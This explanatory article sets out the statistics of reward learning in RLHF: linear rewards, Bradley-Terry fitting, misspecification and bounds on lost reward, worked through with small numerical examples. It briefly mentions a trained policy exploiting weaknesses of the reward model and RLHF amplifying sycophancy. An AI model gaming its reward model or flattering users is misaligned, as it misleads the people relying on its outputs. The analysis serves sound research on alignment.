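# Alignment guarantees that assume linear rewards, and what happens to them when human preferences are non-linear

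## What does it mean to assume that reward is linear in features?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training AI systems on people's judgements about which of two outputs is better. Developers of large language models use it after a model has learned to produce fluent text, to make its responses more helpful and safer. The method depends on a reward, a number that represents how good people think a response is. Developers can't observe this reward directly, so they estimate it from the comparisons and train the model to score well on the estimate.

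Theorists have proven that, roughly, with enough of the right comparisons, this procedure produces a system that does nearly as well as the best possible one. Many of the proofs assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features of the prompt and the response. If people's preferences do not have that form, those proofs do not apply to the system that developers trained.

### From comparisons to a trained system

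Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe a three-stage pipeline. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on good responses written by people. These responses are expensive, and for qualities like tone or politeness there is often no single correct response to write. So in the second stage people do an easier task, which is to pick the better of two responses to the same prompt. In one example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on several language models, someone asked who the South African president is. One response was "Jacob Zuma". The annotator preferred the other, which names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking for recent changes. Developers fit a reward model to many such choices, and in the third stage they optimise the language model against it.

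Write x for the prompt, y for a response and r(x, y) for the reward. To get from rewards to choices, developers usually adopt the Bradley-Terry model:

P(a person picks y₁ over y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. If one response's reward is higher by 1, its chance rises to 73%, and if it is higher by 2, to 88%. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes none of these probabilities, so we can infer the difference between two responses' rewards from comparisons, but not the absolute level.

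Maximum likelihood is the usual method of fitting. It selects the reward function under which the choices that people made were most probable. With n comparisons, where yᵢ⁺ is the response that the annotator picked and yᵢ⁻ the one that the annotator passed over, the estimate r̂ is the function r that maximises

(1/n) Σᵢ log σ(r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻)).

The language model then becomes a policy, π(y|x), a rule that gives each response a probability for each prompt. Developers look for the policy that maximises

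E[r̂(x, y)] − τ · E[KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))].

The averages E are over prompts and the policy's own responses. The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, normally the model from the first stage. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the new policy's responses, and it is zero when the two policies agree. The number τ controls how strong the penalty is. Liu and colleagues explain that without the penalty, the policy may drift far from the reference and exploit weaknesses of the reward model.

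Success means a high true reward, which theorists write r*. Let J(π) be the average of r*(x, y) when prompts arrive as usual and π produces the responses, and let π* be the policy for which J is highest. The suboptimality gap of a trained policy π̂ is

SubOpt(π̂) = J(π*) − J(π̂).

If the best policy averages 2.0 under r* and the trained one averages 1.6, the gap is 0.4. The learned reward r̂ is not in the formula, so a policy can score very well on r̂ and still have a large gap. Developers cannot compute the gap because they do not have r*, so a proven bound on it would be useful. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) bounds this gap for a simplified version of the last stage, in which the policy picks the response with the highest learned reward for each prompt, with no KL penalty.

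### Linear in which features?

A feature map is a fixed function φ(x, y) that turns a prompt and a response into a list of d numbers. The linear reward assumption is the claim that, for some weights θ*,

r*(x, y) = θ*·φ(x, y) = θ*₁φ₁(x, y) + … + θ*_dφ_d(x, y).

Zhu and colleagues assume that the learner knows φ and only has to learn the weights. They also cap the size of the features and the weights, and require the weights to sum to zero so that the comparisons can identify a single θ*. Linearity with a known φ makes fitting much simpler, because the difference between two rewards becomes θ·[φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂)] and maximum likelihood becomes logistic regression, a standard statistical method, on differences between feature lists.

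Whether a reward is linear depends on the features chosen, so a linear reward can still be a curved function of an everyday quantity such as length. Suppose people like longer responses up to a point, and their reward is r* = 4ℓ − ℓ², where ℓ is length in hundreds of words. Responses of 100, 200 and 300 words then earn 3, 4 and 3. If ℓ is the only feature, no weight can reproduce this, since a positive weight makes every longer response better and a negative weight makes every longer response worse. If we add ℓ² as a second feature, the weights 4 and −1 reproduce the reward exactly.

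Any reward is linear in a feature map that includes the reward itself, so the assumption restricts r* only if someone chooses φ before knowing r*. With d features, some set of weights will match any rewards on up to d prompt-response pairs, as long as the pairs' feature vectors are linearly independent. With more than d pairs, the assumption starts to limit which preferences people can have.

For language models, theorists usually take φ to be the network with its last layer removed. The features are then the numbers in the network's final hidden state, from which the last layer computes its output. Liu and colleagues list 768 features for the small version of GPT-2, 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3. The number of possible prompts and responses is vastly larger, so even with 12,288 weights, a linear reward cannot represent most conceivable rewards.

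The theory assumes that the features are known and fixed, but developers often take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and train the whole network on the comparisons. The final step of the resulting reward model is still a weighted sum, but training has changed the features being summed. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that φ can be trained further during reward learning in InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, and they hold it fixed to simplify the analysis. A reward that is far from linear in the pretrained features may be closer to linear in the retrained ones, though nothing in the architecture ensures it.

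### When can a preference be written as a sum?

Economists and decision analysts studied this question decades before language models existed, under the name of multi-attribute utility theory. An attribute is any respect in which options differ, such as a response's accuracy or its politeness. A preference over n attributes is additive if there are functions v₁, …, vₙ, one for each attribute, such that the person always prefers the option with the higher total

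v(a₁, …, aₙ) = v₁(a₁) + … + vₙ(aₙ).

The main condition is mutual preferential independence. For any group of attributes, the person's ranking of combinations within the group must stay the same whatever fixed levels the other attributes are held at. Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, cite Debreu's 1960 work and Keeney and Raiffa's 1976 textbook for the result that, with three or more attributes, an additive value function exists if and only if this condition holds. Debreu (1983), in *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory*, a reprint of the 1960 paper, approached the problem geometrically by asking when a continuous transformation can straighten three families of curves into three families of parallel lines.

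*Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, a survey by Bouyssou and Pirlot of methods for decisions with several criteria, sets out the conditions the theorem requires. At least three attributes must matter to the person, and the attributes must vary finely enough for a change in one to offset a change in another exactly. With only two attributes, the Thomsen condition must also hold. When there are finitely many options, independence is no longer enough. The survey gives a ranking of nine options that satisfies independence but that no sum can reproduce.

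Ordinary preferences break the condition easily. Detail improves an answer to a medical question if the details are right. If they are wrong, more of them makes the answer worse. Four responses might have these true rewards:

| | Brief | Detailed |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 1 | 2 |
| Inaccurate | 0 | −1 |

Detail adds 1 to the reward in the upper row, where the response is accurate, and subtracts 1 in the lower row, where it is inaccurate. Detailed responses therefore rank above brief ones only when they are accurate. If the reward were a sum of separate terms for accuracy and detail, detail would contribute the same amount in both rows. Let a be 1 for an accurate response and d be 1 for a detailed one, with each 0 otherwise. The rewards in the table equal a − d + 2ad, which is not linear in a and d but becomes linear once the product ad is added as a feature.

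Bouyssou and Pirlot give the similar example of a diner who wants red wine with beef and white wine with fish. They note that many authors blame such failures of additivity on a poor choice of attributes, and adding the product feature is the kind of restructuring those authors have in mind. This defence of additivity is weaker than it looks, because the analyst has to know which interaction is missing, and someone who may always revise the attributes afterwards can never be shown wrong.

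Even a preference that passes the test may not suit the Bradley-Terry model, because the theorem concerns only the order of options, while Bradley-Terry uses the distances between them. Smith and Dyer give the example of a person who values a life at q × √l × u(c), where q is quality of health, l is years lived and u(c) is a factor for consumption. This person's preferences satisfy mutual preferential independence. The logarithm of the product is a sum that ranks all lives in the same order but does not preserve the distances between them. If u(c) is 1 and q rises from 0.5 to 1, the product gains 1.0 for a life of 4 years and 3.5 for a life of 49 years, while the logarithm gains 0.69 in both cases.

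Suppose this person chooses by the Bradley-Terry rule, with the product as the reward. They pick the healthier life 73% of the time when both lives last 4 years and 97% of the time when both last 49. The additive version predicts 67% in both cases. For the Bradley-Terry reward to be additive, the person's preferences must also satisfy what Smith and Dyer call difference independence, which means that an improvement in one attribute is worth the same at every level of the others. Some economists have doubted that strength of preference means anything, since no single choice reveals it. Under Bradley-Terry it has a meaning because it determines how often a person picks one option over another, which is also why the theory of learning from comparisons needs it.

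Assuming a linear reward also restricts preferences between lotteries, because a policy produces its responses at random and J is an average. In an example from Bacchus and Grove (2013), *Graphical models for preference and utility*, an agent values being healthy and wealthy at 5, health alone at 2, wealth alone at 1, and neither at 0. A lottery with equal chances of all four outcomes is worth 2 on average. A lottery with equal chances of both or neither is worth 2.5, although the chance of health and the chance of wealth are one half in each lottery. A utility is additive exactly when lotteries that match in the chances for each attribute always have the same average utility, a property called additive independence.

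The same arithmetic applies to responses. Suppose one policy produces the four responses in the table equally often, so its average true reward is 0.5. Another produces only accurate, detailed responses and inaccurate, brief ones, equally often, and its average true reward is 1.0. Both policies are accurate half the time and detailed half the time. Any reward that is linear in a and d gives them the same value, because the average of θ·φ is θ times the average of φ. Under a linear reward, a policy's value depends only on its average features, not on which features occur together.

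The independence conditions are not equivalent to the linear reward assumption. An additive preference may have curved functions vᵢ, as with length, and reward is then linear in the features only if they can express each curve. Features that include products of attributes can also express preferences that are not additive in the attributes. When the features are a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, few of them need correspond to anything an annotator could name, so asking people about trade-offs between attributes cannot settle whether reward is linear in the features.

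### Three errors under one name

Researchers use "misspecification" for several mistakes, and the remedies differ.

Reward misspecification means that the reward class is too small to contain the true reward. For the linear class, this means that no weights θ make θ·φ(x, y) equal to r*(x, y) for every prompt and response, as in the table when a and d are the only features. If the class does contain the true reward, theorists call the reward realizable. More data reduces ordinary estimation error but does not fix misspecification.

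The Bradley-Terry choice model is wrong when people's choices do not follow it. For example, suppose annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each time by 60 to 40. Bradley-Terry then requires all three reward differences around the loop to be positive, but they must also sum to zero. No reward function can satisfy both conditions, so using a larger class of reward functions would not help.

A policy class is too small when the language model cannot represent the best policy. The model then falls short of that policy even with a perfect reward model. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) compares two training methods when this error, reward misspecification, both or neither are present, and finds that the method that does better in one case may do worse in another.

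Other classifications use different categories. *Failure Modes of Learning Reward Models for LLMs and other Sequence Models*, for instance, lists model misspecification alongside ambiguous preferences and reward misgeneralization.

The subject here is a reward class too small to contain the true reward. The other errors matter here where they interact with this one, and they can be hard to distinguish from it. Suppose the true reward r* really is linear, but people choose y₁ over y₂ with probability σ(h(r*(x, y₁)) − h(r*(x, y₂))) for some curved, increasing function h. Their comparisons then have exactly the same distribution as those of people who follow Bradley-Terry with the reward h(r*), which in general is not linear in the features. No number of comparisons can distinguish the two cases. A limited policy class can also hide a bad reward model, if the policy cannot produce the responses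 that the reward model overrates.

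## What does a linear reward model learn when preferences are not linear?

Zhu and colleagues' guarantee relies on a bound on the distance between the learned weights and the true weights θ*. If the true reward is not linear in the features, θ* does not exist. Developers can still fit the weights by maximum likelihood, and with enough comparisons the weights converge to a best-fit value θ̄, which statisticians call the pseudo-true parameter. This value depends on which responses annotators compared as well as on what they prefer.

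### The best-fit parameter

When no parameter value describes the data correctly, maximum likelihood still converges, under general conditions, to the parameter value whose predicted distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the true one. White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, brought together Huber's conditions for this limit to be well defined and Berk's information-theoretic interpretation of it. Vuong, in *Misspecification and Conditional Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, extended White's results to conditional models, which include reward models because they predict only the annotator's choice and take the pair of responses as given.

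To see what this means for comparisons, let D be the distribution from which the compared pairs come. For a pair (y₁, y₂), write Δφ = φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂), let p* be the true probability that an annotator picks y₁, and let p_θ = σ(θ·Δφ) be the probability that the linear model predicts. As the number of comparisons grows, the average log-likelihood approaches

L(θ) = E_D[p* log p_θ + (1 − p*) log(1 − p_θ)].

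The expected log-likelihood equals a constant minus the KL divergence between p* and p_θ, averaged over the comparisons. The weights that maximise it therefore minimise the average divergence.

At the maximum, the derivative of L is zero. The derivative of log σ(z) is 1 − σ(z), and the derivative of log(1 − σ(z)) is −σ(z). Each pair therefore contributes p*(1 − p_θ)Δφ − (1 − p*)p_θΔφ, which simplifies to (p* − p_θ)Δφ. The best-fit parameter solves

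E_D[(p* − σ(θ̄·Δφ)) Δφ] = 0.

The fitted model can mispredict individual pairs, but its errors, weighted by the feature differences, average to zero. Equivalently, it correctly predicts the average features of the winning responses.

L is concave, so it has a single peak as long as the compared responses differ in every feature direction. With other models, some forms of misspecification can keep the estimate from converging even to the best approximation, as Cosma Shalizi notes in his review of White's later monograph.

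If the reward is linear, p* equals σ(θ*·Δφ) for every pair, so the weights θ* make every term in the average zero and solve the equation for any D. If the reward is not linear, the terms are not all zero and cancel only on average, so a different set of comparisons generally gives different weights.

### Three answers and one feature

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the reward model has a single feature φ.

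| Answer | Feature φ | True reward | Linear reward −0.5φ | True minus linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.03 | 0 | −0.03 |
| B | 0.1 | −0.02 | −0.05 | +0.03 |
| C | 1 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0 |

A linear reward with slope −0.5 is never wrong by more than 0.03. No other slope does better, because every linear reward θφ gives answer A a reward of 0, which is off by 0.03. So the worst-case approximation error ε is 0.03, which looks harmless next to the 0.48 difference between the best and worst answers. The example assumes that annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so the learner's only mistake is the shape of the reward.

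Suppose annotators compare only A and B. They pick B with probability σ(0.01), or 50.25%. The first-order condition is

0.1 × [σ(0.01) − σ(0.1θ̄)] = 0,

so 0.1θ̄ = 0.01 and θ̄ = +0.1. The fit is perfect and the KL divergence is zero. The learned rewards for A, B and C are 0, 0.01 and 0.1. A policy that picks the highest learned reward, with no KL penalty, picks C. Its true reward is −0.50 and the best answer's is −0.02, so the suboptimality gap is 0.48, the largest possible with these answers.

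Now suppose annotators compare all three pairs equally often. They pick C over A 38.46% of the time and C over B 38.23% of the time. The condition becomes

0.1 × [0.5025 − σ(0.1θ̄)] + 1 × [0.3846 − σ(θ̄)] + 0.9 × [0.3823 − σ(0.9θ̄)] = 0,

and its solution is θ̄ = −0.495. The policy picks A, and the gap is 0.01. No slope can do better, because B's feature lies between those of A and C and a linear reward never ranks B first.

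| Pairs that annotators compare | Best-fit slope | Policy's answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B only | +0.10 | C | 0.48 |
| A–B 99%, A–C 0.5%, B–C 0.5% | −0.18 | A | 0.01 |
| All three equally | −0.495 | A | 0.01 |
| A–C only | −0.47 | A | 0.01 |
| B–C only | −0.53 | A | 0.01 |

Each pair has its own slope, the difference in reward divided by the difference in feature value. The best-fit slope is a weighted average of these slopes. A pair's weight is roughly proportional to how often annotators compare it, multiplied by the square of its feature difference. A and B have nearly the same feature value, so the A–B pair gets less than 1% of the total weight when annotators compare all pairs equally often.

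For the same reason, a few comparisons that include C would prevent the failure. If A–C and B–C comparisons are equally common, the slope turns negative once more than about one comparison in 440 includes C, so the policy in this example goes wrong only when C is almost absent from the data. Such gaps are still a concern for language models. Liu and colleagues point out that optimisation changes which responses the model generates, and that the new policy may favour outputs that were rare or absent in the preference data. With thousands of features, the comparisons may also provide very little information about many directions in feature space.

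### Why the choice of pairs changes the answer

Statisticians have studied this dependence most fully for ordinary least-squares regression. In *Models as Approximations I*, Buja, Brown and colleagues (2019) consider populations that have the same average response at each input value but different distributions of inputs. They prove that two such populations can have different best-fit slopes if and only if the shared relationship is non-linear. Two research teams studying the same non-linear relationship with the same variables and model could therefore estimate different parameters because their populations have different inputs. *Models as Approximations II* (2016) develops the same approach for regression models in general.

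Two developers with the same annotators and features can therefore learn different rewards because they sampled responses differently. Buja and colleagues also show that a curved relationship can look straight over a narrow range of inputs. The comparisons of A and B are an extreme case, since a line can always be fitted through two points.

The earlier accuracy and detail table, with rewards a − d + 2ad, shows the same effect when the model has only a and d as features. If annotators compare all six pairs equally often, the best-fit weights are 1.83 for accuracy and 0 for detail. Detail gets no weight because its benefit in accurate responses cancels its harm in inaccurate ones, even though it changes the true reward of every response. If annotators instead compare brief with detailed responses of equal accuracy, and both are accurate in 80% of the pairs, the best-fit weight on detail is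 0.57. The model then rates a detailed inaccurate response above a brief inaccurate one, although people prefer the brief one.

If the model is correct, the choice of pairs affects only how precise the estimates are. Han, Luo and Xu (2026) prove in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* that, when each item has its own score, maximum likelihood converges to the true scores under general comparison designs. Their error bound for a pair depends on how well the comparisons connect the two items and how well connected the whole network of comparisons is. In a model with separate scores, comparing only A and B would leave C's score undetermined, but the linear model assigns C a reward by extending the line.

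*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) describes a target that does not depend on how often annotators compared each pair. It scores a set of items by a least-squares fit to the true log-odds of every pair, with equal weight on each pair. Applied to the three answers with their one feature, the same idea gives a slope of −0.495 regardless of how the comparisons are distributed. But it requires an estimate of the log-odds for A–C and B–C, so someone still has to collect those comparisons or model them by other means.

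### More data narrows the interval around the wrong value

Suppose a developer has compared only A and B, and collects more comparisons of that pair. The standard error of the learned slope is about 20/√n. With 10,000 comparisons it is 0.2, twice the size of the slope. The learned slope is positive in about 69% of possible datasets, and the policy's average gap is about 0.33. With a million comparisons, the standard error is 0.02 and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.14. The slope is then almost certain to be positive, so the gap is almost certain to be 0.48. More data makes the policy worse on average because, in the smaller dataset, noise sometimes makes the slope negative and the policy picks A by luck.

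In general, the learned weights θ̂ vary around θ̄ in a way that we can calculate. Geyer (2003), in *5601 Notes*, a set of course notes on the subject, gives the steps. The derivative of the log-likelihood is zero at θ̂. Expanding it around θ̄ gives

θ̂ − θ̄ ≈ H⁻¹ × (1/n) Σᵢ (Zᵢ − pᵢ)Δφᵢ,

where Zᵢ is 1 if the annotator picked y₁ and 0 otherwise, pᵢ is the probability that the best-fit model predicts, and H measures how sharply the log-likelihood curves at its peak. The terms in the sum have mean zero, by the first-order condition. For large n, √n(θ̂ − θ̄) is therefore approximately normal with mean zero and variance

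H⁻¹VH⁻¹, where H = E_D[p(1 − p)ΔφΔφᵀ] and V = E_D[(Z − p)²ΔφΔφᵀ].

This is called the sandwich variance because V sits between two copies of H⁻¹. If the model is correct, V equals H and the formula reduces to H⁻¹, the usual variance. If the model is wrong, the average of (Z − p)² for a pair is p*(1 − p*) + (p* − p)², which generally differs from p(1 − p), so the usual standard errors may be too large or too small.

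The correction can matter a lot. Buja and colleagues regressed the number of homeless people in 505 Los Angeles census tracts on six tract characteristics. For the share of industrial property, the sandwich standard error was 1.84 times the usual one, which reduced the t-value from 2.8 to 1.5. For median income, it was 0.58 times the usual one.

The sandwich correction barely changes the standard error in the three-answer example. When annotators compare only A and B, the model predicts every observed choice probability correctly, so V = H and the sandwich and ordinary standard errors are identical. When they compare all three pairs equally, both standard errors are 0.0264 with 10,000 comparisons. The sandwich corrects the estimated spread of θ̂ around θ̄ but doesn't change θ̄, so it cannot correct the bias, the difference between the best-fit reward and the true reward. A valid 95% interval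 for θ̄ therefore doesn't show how far the linear reward is from the true reward at C.

In *On the So-Called "Huber Sandwich Estimator" and "Robust Standard Errors"*, Freedman (2009) objected that the sandwich estimator is unlikely to help much when the model is nearly correct, because the usual standard errors are then nearly correct too. If the model is seriously wrong, the sandwich may give the right variance, but for parameters that are probably meaningless except as descriptive statistics. Buja and colleagues reply that analysts inevitably work with flawed models, because they fail to detect some flaws and tolerate others for the sake of a useful simplification.

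Their defence is reasonable when the goal is to summarise the data, but developers optimise a policy against a reward model, and the policy may choose responses far from those in the data. The slope of +0.1 accurately summarises how people compare A with B, but it is the worst possible guide to choosing among all three answers. White acknowledges in his abstract that the estimate converges to a well-defined limit but may or may not be consistent for the parameters of interest. He also proposed tests for misspecification based on the relation between V and H.

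### Recent results for misspecified reward models

*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) treats this question most directly for RLHF. It defines the target as the best-fit parameter θ̄ and allows either the reward model or the choice model to be wrong. Its method, variance-reduced preference optimisation (VRPO), first trains a richer auxiliary model to predict preferences. It then samples fresh pairs of responses from the reference policy and uses the auxiliary model to predict which response people would choose. VRPO adds the reward model's average loss on these artificial comparisons to the usual loss, and subtracts the loss that the auxiliary model predicts for the real pairs. If the reference policy produced the real pairs, the two extra terms cancel on average, so the method has the same target θ̄ but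 less noise.

Ye and colleagues prove that the average of the estimates, with or without their method, is within order 1/n of θ̄. They also decompose the suboptimality gap. Let R(θ) be the gap of the policy trained on weights θ, and J(θ) its average true reward. Then

E[R(θ̂)] = R(θ̄) + trace(Var(θ̂) × (−∇²J(θ̄))) + smaller terms.

The second term shrinks as the data grows, and VRPO shrinks it further when the model is misspecified. The first term, R(θ̄), is the same for both methods and does not depend on n. It is 0.48 with the A–B comparisons.

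Their conclusion that less variance means a smaller gap depends on the theorem's additional regularity conditions. The formula has no term for the gradient of J at θ̄. If θ̄ does not maximise J, such a term would generally be of order 1/n, as large as the variance term, so the conditions have to exclude it. But maximum likelihood chooses θ̄ to predict comparisons, which does not ensure that θ̄ maximises J. In the example where annotators compare only A and B, reducing the variance of the slope raises the average gap. The theorem does not cover this example, because a policy that always picks the top-scoring answer changes abruptly when the slope crosses zero.

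Ye and colleagues also ran an experiment with a known true reward, a sentiment classifier's score for continuations of movie reviews. They generated preferences from these scores with the Bradley-Terry model, so the choice model was correct. They compared VRPO with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the preferences without a separate reward model. The preference probabilities implied by DPO's fitted reward differed substantially from the true ones, and VRPO achieved higher average rewards. When both its auxiliary model and its reference policy were correct, VRPO scored about 0.95 out of a maximum of 1 at most sampling temperatures. When both were wrong, it scored below 0.8. These results support the claim that VRPO helps in practice, but the average reward doesn't show how much of the shortfall is due to R(θ̄) and how much is due to noise.

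*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) also describes a limit on what more comparisons can achieve. The true reward has Bradley-Terry parameters, but the learner cannot fully observe the situation and has to compute the features from an imperfect estimate of it. The bound on the parameter error has three terms: a statistical error, an error from the mismatched features, and an error from regularisation. More preference data directly reduces only the statistical error. With a suitable choice of regularisation, the other two are of order √ε_b for small ε_b, where ε_b measures how inaccurate the learner's estimate is. This is an upper bound, so the actual remaining error may be smaller.

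A misspecified choice model can also reverse the direction of a learned preference. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs an example with four responses in two groups, in which the true preferences do not follow the Bradley-Terry model for any reward function. A log-odds measure computed from those preferences favours the first group in comparisons between the groups, but the best-fit Bradley-Terry rewards are lower on average for that group. As with the three answers, the fit depends on how pairs are sampled, and here they are sampled from the base policy.

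Researchers have also developed confidence intervals for learned rewards, but these often assume that the model is correct. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) allows annotators to differ in how they respond to rewards, and proves that the estimates are approximately normal around a true parameter. If no true parameter exists, that theorem does not apply. *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* (2026) provides inference that does not require a correct model of outcomes, but for a related problem in which the learner observes numerical outcomes and changes its choices as data arrives. One of its targets is the best linear approximation to a possibly non-linear reward. A comparable method for RLHF would also have to handle pairwise choices and differences between annotators. Liu and colleagues describe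 valid inference under such complications as largely an open problem.

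## How much can the trained policy lose?

In the three-answer example, one linear reward is within 0.03 of the true reward for every answer, but the policy trained on A–B comparisons loses 0.48, 16 times as much. When developers fit a linear reward and then optimise a policy against it, the loss can be many times the approximation error ε. The multiple depends on the data, the number of features and, in tasks with many steps, how far ahead the system has to plan. A system that instead copies the average features of good behaviour loses at most about 2ε relative to the behaviour it copies.

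### Copying average features

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied how a system can learn a task from an expert's demonstrations when nobody can write down the reward. Their main example is driving, where people trade off speed, distance from other cars, choice of lane and much else. They assume that the reward in a state s is w*·φ(s), with features between 0 and 1 and weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1. A reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one, for some γ below 1. The expected total reward of a policy π is then w*·μ(π), where

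μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …].

Their algorithm looks for a policy whose μ is close to the expert's. In each round it finds the weights under which the expert outperforms every policy found so far by the largest margin, and trains a policy that is optimal for those weights. It stops when no weights give the expert a margin above a small tolerance κ. Some mixture of the policies then has a μ within κ of the expert's. Because the true weight vector w* has length at most 1, the mixture's true reward is also within κ of the expert's, even if the algorithm never finds w*.

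Now suppose that the reward is not linear, so that R*(s) = w*·φ(s) + e(s). Abbeel and Ng remark, without proof, that the policy is then worse than the expert by no more than the order of the largest |e(s)|. The remark is easy to check. For the expert's policy π_E and the learned policy π̃,

J(π_E) − J(π̃) = w*·[μ(π_E) − μ(π̃)] + E[Σₜ γᵗe(sₜ) | π_E] − E[Σₜ γᵗe(sₜ) | π̃].

The first term is at most κ. If e_max is the largest |e(s)|, each of the other two terms is at most e_max(1 + γ + γ² + …) = e_max/(1 − γ) in absolute value. The loss is therefore at most κ + 2e_max/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, the second part of this bound is 200e_max, but total reward accumulates over about 100 steps, so this part is about 2e_max per step. When the task is to give a single response, the bound is κ + 2e_max, or κ + 2ε if w* is the best linear approximation.

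Nothing else multiplies the error, because the guarantee doesn't depend on predicting the reward of unfamiliar behaviour. The algorithm may propose bad weights, and a policy trained on them may behave strangely. But that policy's features then differ from the expert's, and the algorithm can measure the difference by running the policy and account for it in the next round.

A loss of 2ε can occur. In the earlier table of accurate and detailed responses, the best linear function of accuracy and detail, including a constant term, misstates the reward by 0.5 for each of the four responses. Suppose the expert gives accurate, detailed responses half the time and inaccurate, brief ones the other half, for an average reward of 1.0. A policy that splits evenly between accurate, brief responses and inaccurate, detailed ones has the same average features but an average reward of 0, so the loss is 1.0,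 twice the error of 0.5.

This guarantee compares the policy with the expert, not the best possible policy, so a bad expert produces a bad policy. Abbeel and Ng tested the algorithm in a driving simulator, where one of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles. In one style, the driver tried to hit as many cars as possible, and the algorithm learned to imitate this. The collision feature averaged 0.117 for the human driver and 0.133 for the learned policy. RLHF is supposed to improve on demonstrations, so it has to predict the reward of responses that nobody demonstrated.

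### From reward error to lost reward

Let r̂ be the learned reward and Ĵ(π) its average under a policy π. Adding and subtracting the same terms gives

J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

If the trained policy π̂ maximises the learned reward, the middle bracket is at most zero. So

SubOpt(π̂) ≤ E_π*[r* − r̂] + E_π̂[r̂ − r*].

The trained policy π̂ can lose at most the amount by which the reward model underrates the best policy, plus the amount by which it overrates π̂. Errors on responses that neither policy gives don't affect this bound. But training selects for high learned reward, so π̂ tends to choose responses that the reward model overrates.

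A KL penalty increases the loss by at most τ · KL(π* ‖ π_ref), averaged over prompts, because a policy that maximises the penalised reward may give up some learned reward to stay near the reference policy. For instance, if the reference policy gives the best response a probability of 1% and τ is 0.1, the extra loss is at most 0.1 × log(100), or about 0.46.

If the learned reward were within ε of the true reward everywhere, the gap without the penalty would be at most 2ε. In the three-answer example, 2ε is 0.06. But maximum likelihood doesn't minimize the worst-case error. After training on A–B comparisons, the learned reward is 0.03 too high for the best answer, B, and 0.60 too high for the policy's choice, C. The gap is therefore at most 0.60 − 0.03 = 0.57, and its actual value is 0.48.

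### How far off can a linear fit be?

*Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) bounds this kind of error in bandit problems, where a learner chooses among actions and observes the reward of each action it tries. Here the actions are responses. Suppose the learner observes the true rewards of responses drawn from a distribution D and fits a linear reward by least squares. The true reward is θ·φ + e, where |e| ≤ ε. The matrix Σ = E_D[φφᵀ], which is the data covariance without the mean subtracted, describes how far the data extend in each direction of feature space.

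With unlimited data, the fitted weights differ from θ by Σ⁻¹E_D[eφ]. For a response with feature vector v, the fitted reward therefore differs from the linear reward θ·v by

E_D[e · vᵀΣ⁻¹φ] ≤ ε · E_D|vᵀΣ⁻¹φ| ≤ ε√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v).

The last step holds because an average absolute value is never larger than the root mean square. Write ‖v‖_D for √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v), the length of v as measured by the inverse data covariance. With one feature, it is the response's feature value divided by the root-mean-square value in the data, so a length of 9 means that the response is nine times as far out as a typical data point. Since the true reward is itself up to ε away from θ·v, the total error at the response is at most

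ε(1 + ‖v‖_D).

In RLHF, the data are comparisons, so Σ uses feature differences Δφ instead of φ. The approximation errors of two responses can differ by up to 2ε, so for responses with feature vectors v and v′, the error in the predicted reward difference is at most 2ε(1 + ‖v − v′‖_D). This is exact for a least-squares fit to the log-odds. The Bradley-Terry likelihood gives the same formula if we weight each comparison in Σ by the average slope of σ between the true and fitted log-odds, and rescale the weights to average 1. When the log-odds are between −1 and 1, the slopes are all between 0.20 and 0.25, so the weighting makes little difference.

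When annotators compare only A and B, every feature difference in the data is 0.1. B and C differ by 0.9, so the length is 0.9/0.1 = 9 and the error in their predicted difference is at most 2 × 0.03 × (1 + 9) = 0.60. The actual error is 0.57. Of this, 0.54 arises because the approximation errors at A and B differ by 0.06, and the fitted line multiplies that difference by nine between B and C. When annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the root-mean-square feature difference is 0.78. The policy then picks A instead of B. The length between these two answers is 0.1/0.78 = 0.13, so the gap is at most 0.07. The actual gap is 0.01.

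If A–C and B–C comparisons are equally common, the formula also guarantees that the policy avoids C once about one comparison in 135 includes C. In fact, one in 440 is enough, so the guarantee requires roughly three times as many comparisons with C as necessary.

### The best possible data

Better data can shorten these lengths, but only up to a point. For any distribution D, the average of ‖φ‖²_D over the data is the trace of Σ⁻¹Σ, which is d. Some response must therefore have a length of at least √d. A theorem that Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 shows that some distribution achieves this minimum, so that no response has a length above √d. With the best possible data, the bound on the gap is therefore

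2ε(1 + √d).

The same argument works for comparisons, with feature differences in place of features. In the three-answer example, d is 1 and the best choice is to compare only A and C, the pair furthest apart.

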